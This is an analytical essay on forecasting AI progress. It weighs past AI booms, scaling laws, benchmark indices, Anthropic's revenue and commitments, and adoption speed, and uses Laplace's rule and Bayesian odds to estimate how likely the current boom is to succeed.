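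In April, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked for forecasts of the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by December. The figure in April was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 4 hours. If the figure doubled every four months, it would reach about 6 hours by December, so all three groups expected slower growth than that.

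Scoring forecasts early can mislead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that AI revenue would reach a rate of about $100 billion a year. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged revenue to be well behind this forecast, since Anthropic's annual rate was about $20 billion in the spring. Fortune reported in November that the company's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year. Aschenbrenner's forecast of $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026 was too low, as the total was heading for $650 billion or more.

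### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept a more careful record than most sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

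Brooks has been right about machines that have to move around in the world. He said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He also said electric cars would not reach 30% of American sales before 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%. Robots that help old people wash and get out of bed have been even slower to arrive than he expected.

Brooks's clearest miss is his forecast that a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like would arrive no earlier than 2032. He admits that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco eight years before that date. He doesn't fully count it, because remote staff can intervene and the cars are more restricted than human drivers in where they stop. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, calls this category "hemming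 and hawing". Even with human help, the service was carrying passengers in 2024, and a city planner who relied on the forecast would have been unprepared.

Brooks also predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas already in print. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction. They fit his dates and came from published work, but they are deep neural networks, so the prediction would have led a reader in 2018 to look for the wrong thing.

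Most of Brooks's forecasts say that an event will happen "no earlier than" a given year. They were useful in 2018, when companies were promising earlier dates, but such a forecast can fail only if the event comes early. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2040" beside every technology would have a perfect score today. In mid-2026 Brooks settled seven more predictions before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open.

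### Which forecasts to trust, and which get remembered

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI made before 1973 were decades too early. In the 1980s and again after 2012, the worst overestimates were about how soon businesses, hospitals and cars could use methods that had worked in demonstrations. Since 2021, the largest errors in forecasts of AI performance on tests with checkable answers have been underestimates. Recent revenue forecasts have also been too low, but Amodei's forecast about code and the *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. Correcting every forecast in the same direction would therefore have made many of them worse.

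Even this pattern depends on which forecasts were made public. Suppose that in 1972 the 27% who expected human-level AI within twenty years had been ten times as likely as their colleagues to say so in public. Almost 80% of the published forecasts would then have come from this group, and a historian would have concluded that the field was euphoric. AI Impacts found a milder version of this effect. In about half of its comparisons, surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

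People can count vague forecasts as hits or misses to suit their argument. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would need "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. That range was honest about how little he knew, but it is too wide to show whether he forecast better than a rival. Publishing every forecast with its grade is better. The State of AI Report, an annual review, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its one-year forecasts from 2018 to 2025. Whether 48% full hits is a good score depends on how likely each outcome seemed when it was forecast.

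Selection bias now also favors people who expected rapid AI progress. Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, describes a 2015 conference where he met people who were worried about advanced AI and dismissed their concerns. Several went on to important careers in the field, and he now gives much more weight to forecasts from their community. He is right that they saw something most institutions missed, but he now works for a funder in the field and is naming people who turned out to be right. He acknowledges one group from the same tradition whose speculation was often badly wrong, the futurists known as Extropians. A fair assessment of the community would have to include everyone's forecasts from 2015, but few people at the conference are likely to have written theirs down.

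## What the booms share, where the present one differs, and how to weigh them

A forecast based on a single earlier boom tends to depend on which boom is chosen. Expert systems suggest a bust, while the neural networks of 1990 suggest that today's doubters will be proved wrong in twenty years. Comparing all seven cases makes it harder to pick one that fits a preferred conclusion.

| Case | Range of tasks | Did more computing and data help? | Upkeep | Who paid | Main promise | How it ended |
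|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958–71 | Sorting simple patterns | Not beyond the limits of one layer | Never in regular use | US Navy | Machines that see, speak and translate | Researchers and funders moved on |
| Expert systems, 1980–93 | One narrow job each | No, people had to write the rules | Very high | Companies, investors, governments | Specialists' skill for any firm | Most suppliers failed, some systems lasted |
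| Neural networks, 1986–2012 | Recognising patterns, one network per task | Yes, but both were scarce | New training for each task | Companies, investors, some public money | Machines that learn to see and hear | Faded, then succeeded in 2012 |
| 4GLs and CASE, 1980–95 | Reports and routine business systems | Hardly | High if staff edited generated code | Companies | Far fewer programmers | CASE faded, SQL lasted |
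| Model-driven and no-code tools, 2001–25 | Control software, office forms | Hardly | Low in narrow uses | Companies | Software without hand-written code | Lasted in narrow areas |
| Radiology and driverless cars, 2012–26 | One finding per model, driving in chosen areas | Yes, but slowly for rare events | New approvals, remote staff | Technology firms, carmakers, hospitals | Replacement of radiologists and drivers in about five years | Late and still growing |
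| Coding agents, 2021–26 | Most programming, much office work | Yes | Human review, long-term cost unknown | Investors and customers | AI that writes nearly all code | Still under way |

Every case involved a real result and promises that went beyond it, so the third column is more useful for telling the cases apart. In four of the first six cases, more computing and data could not fix the main weakness, and the technology either disappeared or settled into a narrow area. In the other two, more computing and data could fix it, and much of what people had promised did arrive, but late.

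With so few cases, a pattern this tidy could easily be an accident. If a feature is present or absent at random in each of six cases, it has a 1 in 32 chance of dividing them exactly into the successes and the failures. Someone who tries 20 such features has a 47% chance of finding at least one that fits. But this pattern has better support than its fit, because LeCun's group predicted in 1995, before anyone knew the outcome, that larger databases would favour neural networks.

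*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) explains part of the column mathematically. A single perceptron unit must get at least one of the four exclusive-or cases wrong, so its error rate cannot fall below 25% however many examples it sees. The networks of the 1980s could represent the right answer, but nobody had a reliable way to find the weights. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that finding them is NP-complete for a network with only two hidden threshold units. Their theorem concerns the hardest cases, though, and researchers now routinely train networks with billions of weights. A proof of difficulty helps a forecaster only if it applies to the problems people need to solve.

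### What a larger model buys

Researchers measure how badly a language model predicts the next piece of text with a number called the loss. As models grow, the loss falls along a power law:

loss = E + A / N^α

N is the number of weights, and E is the error that would remain in a model of any size, because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the size of the removable error, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 in a 2022 paper.

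Suppose a model has a removable error of 1. A model ten times as large has a removable error of 10^−0.34, or 0.46. The error falls to 0.21 at a hundred times the size and 0.10 at a thousand times. Halving it takes a model nearly eight times as large. An enthusiast can call this progress steady because each tenfold increase removes 54% of the remaining error, while a sceptic can just as fairly say that returns are diminishing, because the three steps remove 0.54, 0.25 and 0.11 and each costs far more than the last.

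This predictability is new. In 1988 DARPA had no measured curve to extend, so it had to guess whether large neural networks would work. A laboratory today can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

The curve describes models whose training data grow along with their size, and nobody can be sure that it continues beyond the sizes tested. People also can't tell from a lower loss which jobs the model will be able to do.

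Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, argues that the growth is nearly over. He converted the power law into scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, and fitted an S-shaped curve anchored on two models. The curve reaches 90%, his proxy for human-level AI, at about 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Reaching 95% takes over five times as much computing. Somewhat further along the curve, a tenfold increase in computing adds three points, and eventually less than one.

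Some of this flattening comes from the test itself, because no model can score above 100% and any curve of scores has to level off near the top, even if the models are still getting better at harder problems. Shukla also relies on only two anchor points, and takes an exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to the number of weights and applies it to total computing. A model that scores 90% on a multiple-choice exam can still fail at most jobs.

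The argument is stronger when it is about resources. If every equal improvement needs several times more computing and data, companies must eventually run short of money, electricity or text. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in June 2024: "Scaling will run out. The question is when." That is almost certainly true, but without a date it does little to help a forecast for 2027 or 2030.

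The results of 2026 count against an early stall. In the year after Shukla wrote, the best score on the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects rose from a few per cent to over 40%. Larger models contributed, but so did reinforcement learning and letting models work for longer on each problem. Shukla had expected such improvements to take over from scale, so his narrow claim that scale alone is not enough may well be right. But readers would have been wrong to infer from it that AI was about to stall.

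### Wide across subjects, narrower across kinds of work

XCON could configure a computer but not diagnose an infection, and MYCIN could do nothing beyond what its rules covered. Many people claim that present models are far more general. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one scale, gives some evidence for this.

Epoch AI can compare models even if they haven't all taken the same tests. Suppose an older model scores 90% on an easy test and 40% on a hard one, and a newer model has taken only the hard test and scored 70%. The older model's scores show roughly how much harder the hard test is, so we can estimate how the newer model would do on the easy one. With enough overlaps like this, Epoch AI can place every model and test on the same scale.

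According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, five points above the previous one. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equals about four months' progress at that rate. A week later, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched the score, so the record probably did not depend on one company's secret.

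Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a single scale can be informative. Nobody could have built such an index for the expert systems of 1985. But the points have no natural meaning, so a gain of 14 points does not correspond to any particular share of a job. Most of the underlying tests also have answers that a computer can check.

Mathematical proofs are a more demanding test of the same ability. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Their formal proof is in Lean, a program that checks every step, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. More proofs followed, some from Google.

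Georgetown and IBM chose the sentences for their 1954 translation demonstration, and in 1958 the Navy's demonstrators chose a task that suited the perceptron. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so it was not chosen to make a language model look good. The training data contained no correct proof, and whether a proof passes Lean's check does not depend on whether it impresses a judge. The proof is still evidence of what the models can do at their best, not of how reliable they are, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom the ones they fail to solve.

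It also answers the main technical argument in Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). Haigh accepts that after 2010 the surprises in AI began to come "on the upside", with programs that mastered Go and predicted protein shapes. He doubts that chatbots belong on that list, because he thinks they stitch together imitations of their training text.

Haigh tested this with the Monty Hall problem, a famous game show puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching raises the chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Haigh changed a word or two to make six versions in which switching does not help. In one, the host opens the door with the car behind it. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. A system that understood the puzzle would have noticed the change, so Haigh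 concluded that ChatGPT was repeating the usual answer. He thought a technology that "excels at faking intelligence" was an unlikely foundation for real intelligence.

Haigh's experiment was good, and its result was accurate for the chatbot he tested. It has failed as an argument about what such models could ever do, because a model can't produce a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis by repeating the usual one. His method of changing a familiar test and running it again is still a good way to find out how well a model will handle unfamiliar work.

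A newer experiment found a limit that has lasted longer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had those papers' authors grade the results. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the graders rejected both of their papers. One weakness was that the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even so, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, which agrees with METR's findings about agents' judgement.

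A single present-day model can work on law, chemistry and software, but it does much better in each when somebody has already defined what a right answer looks like. Its breadth is therefore more conditional than its promoters usually imply. Expert systems were instead limited by subject, and no amount of checking helped them outside their subject.

### Customers who pay for what they use

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. The whole expert systems market was worth about $400 million. Even if prices have tripled since then, that would be $1.2 billion today, or about one week of Anthropic's revenue.

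Most of Anthropic's revenue came from charges for the amount of data its models process, and less from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Customers who pay by the amount processed have at least used the product, whereas companies bought CASE tools and left them unused. But use doesn't prove that customers benefited. Some companies are still experimenting, and some start-ups that build on Claude are presumably paying with their investors' money.

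Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144% to about 47% in the third quarter, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Four more quarters at 47% would still multiply revenue by more than four.

The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent about $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The operating loss was about three cents for each dollar of revenue. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. The net loss is therefore poor evidence about whether customers pay enough to cover the cost of serving them.

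The commitments are more worrying. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected computing payments not included in the headline total. At the third-quarter rate, $895.4 billion is about 13 years of revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, it would require payments of about $90 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current revenue of $68 billion a year. The actual payments may come later, when revenue is higher, but the company can meet them only if it keeps growing.

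The revenue and the commitments are different kinds of evidence. Customers paid the $17 billion for something they had used. The commitments show what Anthropic expects, and confident expectations were common in every earlier boom.

### What a crash would change

Haigh argues that investors will be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype, because investors in the hottest areas always are. "Always" is too strong, since Oracle's early shareholders did very well out of databases, but his examples show that investors can do badly even when a technology succeeds. Railways transformed the United States in the later nineteenth century, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000, but had dropped out of the top 50 by the time Haigh wrote, although its sales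 and profits had grown.

A crash in AI shares would leave most of the technology in place. Researchers would still know the published methods, and existing models would still run. A new owner could buy a bankrupt company's data centres cheaply, much as J. P. Morgan bought up struggling railways in the 1880s. Customers who found a coding agent worth its price before the crash would probably still want one afterwards.

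Progress could still slow, because it has depended on rising spending. Haigh reports that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train and that companies expected the next generation to cost over $1 billion. Suppose a laboratory needs ten times as much computing for its next model, but its budget stops growing. If the price of computing halves every two years, the laboratory must wait more than six and a half years before it can afford the computing. If better methods also halve the amount of computing needed every two years, the wait is about half as long. AI chips also become outdated much sooner than railway track, so whoever bought the data centres would get less lasting value than Morgan got from the railways.

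*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how such a crash could happen. In the model, investment rises when supply meets strong demand. The investment creates more supply, which uses up the demand, and investment then falls until demand recovers. If investment is too high, the market keeps swinging between boom and bust. When growth in one technology also encourages growth in related ones, the swings can become chaotic.

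The model is a reasonable account of how a bust can happen without a technical mistake. But Roman and Bertolotti matched its booms and busts to trading in non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, which is not strong evidence about AI. In their equations, the same variable can stand for demand, production or performance, even though a panic could collapse demand for AI without making existing AI models perform any worse.

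Who funds AI research affects which shocks endanger it. Governments funded most of it in the twentieth century, so a change in the law could cut off the money, as the Mansfield Amendment helped to do. Investors and customers now provide most of the funding, so the field depends less on any single official but is more exposed to the stock market. Share prices fell sharply in November 2026, at about the time of the Riemann proof, but this doesn't show how a long slump would affect research, because Anthropic had already paid for the work behind the proof.

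### Slow adoption of a fast technology

The most durable sceptical argument holds even if AI keeps improving. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took a long time to change the world. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people to adopt them, and argue that different factors limit the speed of each. They expect the large economic effects to take decades.

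*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that this would be true even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. It therefore advises readers not to move towards the normal-technology view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing, or away from it because of the next breakthrough. In effect, it treats news about capabilities as almost no evidence about how soon society will change.

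Figures on use can test this argument in a way that benchmarks can't. One of Narayanan's favourite examples, quoted by O'Reilly, is the low use of models that reason at length before answering. Nearly a year after they first appeared, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users tried them on a given day. That looks like the slow change of habits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But their own guide acknowledges that use rose dramatically after OpenAI made GPT-5 choose the reasoning model automatically. A supplier can therefore sometimes overcome users' habits with a software update.

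*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) divides software work into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result, and argues that AI has greatly shortened only the building. It cites a study by Federal Reserve economists, who found that the number of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. That effect is modest in any one year, but if it persisted for ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer jobs than without AI.

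Companies have often blamed AI for job cuts that it did not cause. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms that file mass layoff notices to tick a box if AI was a reason. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and only 2% because of AI they had already deployed. Counts of announced AI layoffs therefore partly measure executives' expectations of AI rather than its effects so far.

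Narayanan and Kapoor give weaker support for the "won't" in their title. They say that once AI can make a decision, people will move on to more valuable decisions, and that this process has no limit. If so, it is hard to see what result could prove them wrong. They also cite the disappointed hopes for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but this precedent has the same weakness as Schwab's list of failed tools.

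The evidence up to 2026 mostly supports Kapoor and colleagues on the pace of change in the wider economy. But twenty months is a short time to test a claim about decades, and most people would not call adoption slow when revenue grows twelvefold in a year. Kapoor and colleagues now say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, so they disagree with the enthusiasts mainly about what happens outside the laboratory.

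The enthusiasts' best reply is that AI may speed up AI research. The journalist Derek Thompson, who admires the "normal technology" essay, describes the rival expectation that AI able to write its own code will start a cycle of self-improvement. None of the six earlier cases had anything like this. DEC's XCON, for example, could not design a better expert system. In its amended share-offering document, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI #193*. Companies have legal reasons to mention even unlikely risks in such documents, but "imminently" is an unusually strong word for a routine precaution.

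Faster research would justify a more optimistic forecast of AI capabilities, but it would have less effect on a forecast about hospitals or factories, where Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits would still apply. If agents can speed up only the checkable half of AI research, Brooks's formula limits the overall speedup to a factor of two, however fast the agents become.

### Counting the booms

Suppose that a boom succeeds if the technology does most of the work its promoters promised within about ten years. By that standard, the perceptron, expert systems, the neural networks of the 1980s and the programming tools all failed. It would still be rash to conclude from these four failures that the next boom has no chance.

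Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to avoid that conclusion. After s successes in n cases, it puts the chance that the next case succeeds at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule follows from treating every possible success rate as equally likely before seeing any cases. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no successes in four cases, it gives 1/6, or about 17%.

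If we split the programming tools into fourth-generation languages, CASE, model-driven development and no-code platforms, the record becomes no successes in seven, and the rule gives 1/9, or 11%. The figure changes only because we have divided the same history differently. These figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the chance that AI will succeed.

The lower figure is probably too low, because the rule treats each case as an independent trial. The four kinds of programming tool all relied on their designers' foresight, so someone who had watched the first three fail would learn little from the fourth. The booms of the 1980s also influenced one another. The seven cases may therefore provide no more evidence than three or four independent ones.

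A larger difficulty is that the promise of neural networks in the 1980s was premature rather than false. If they count as a success, the record is one success in four and Laplace's rule gives 1/3, twice the earlier figure. Whether they count depends on how much time the forecaster allows for a promise to be fulfilled.

The choice of cases can also bias the comparison. People who study disappointments look for failures, so machine translation appears in histories of AI as the failure of 1966 much more often than as the free service that millions of people use today. Electricity, railways and the internet make an encouraging reference class, but it has the opposite bias because it includes only technologies that have already changed the world. Its base rate of success is therefore 100%, while a list of AI winters has a base rate of zero for the same kind of reason. The fairest class would consist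 of technologies that looked about as promising as AI does now, chosen without knowing how they turned out, but nobody has compiled one.

### Adding what is new

Bayes's rule shows how far new evidence should move a base rate. The calculation is easiest with odds, because the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A chance of 1/6 means odds of 1 to 5. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves those odds to 2 to 5, a chance of 2/7, or 29%. A ratio of 5 moves them to 5 to 5, or 50%. The table repeats the calculation for the other ways of counting, again only as an illustration.

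| Record of past booms | Starting chance | After a ratio of 2 | After a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in seven | 11% | 20% | 38% |
| None in four | 17% | 29% | 50% |
| One in four | 33% | 50% | 71% |

A careful person could defend almost any number in this table. Two people who agree about the new evidence can still reach 20% and 50% because they counted past booms differently. Much of the public disagreement over AI hype seems to come from this difference in counting.

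Excitement should hardly change the odds. It accompanied relational databases as well as expert systems, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and odds of 1 to 5 stay at about 1 to 5. Chief executives' confidence is therefore weak evidence that AI will deliver, and absurd publicity is equally weak evidence that it won't.

Better evidence comes from features that would be surprising in a boom that was going to fail. Suppose half of the technologies that kept their promises had reached this stage with one method that worked across many fields and kept improving with scale, but only a tenth of those that disappointed had done so. The ratio of the two shares would be 5. If the second share were a quarter, the ratio would be 2. No one has the records to measure these shares, so estimating them is a matter of judgement. Among the six earlier cases, the neural network of the early 1990s came closest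 to such a method, and it later succeeded. This favours a higher ratio, but a single case is weak evidence.

Scaling, breadth and revenue have largely the same cause, because better models score higher on more tests and attract more customers. Once a forecaster knows that the models have improved, the higher scores and extra customers are less surprising. If each of the three has a ratio of 2 on its own, their combined ratio is therefore likely to be much nearer to 2 than to 8. Multiplying the ratios as if the three were independent would be a mistake that raises 17% to 62%.

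Unfavourable evidence belongs in the same calculation. Programmers who use agents produce far more code but only somewhat more finished software, and agents still struggle when nobody has defined success. Both are probably more common in a boom that is going to disappoint. If their combined likelihood ratio is 1/2, they lower a forecast of 50% back to 33%.

The ratio also depends on the question. The Riemann proof has an enormous ratio for whether AI can do difficult intellectual work with checkable answers, because it would have been extremely unlikely if language models could only imitate their training data. Its ratio is only a little above 1 for whether most companies will have reorganised their offices around AI by 2030, because it is almost no evidence of how quickly an insurance company can change the way it handles claims.
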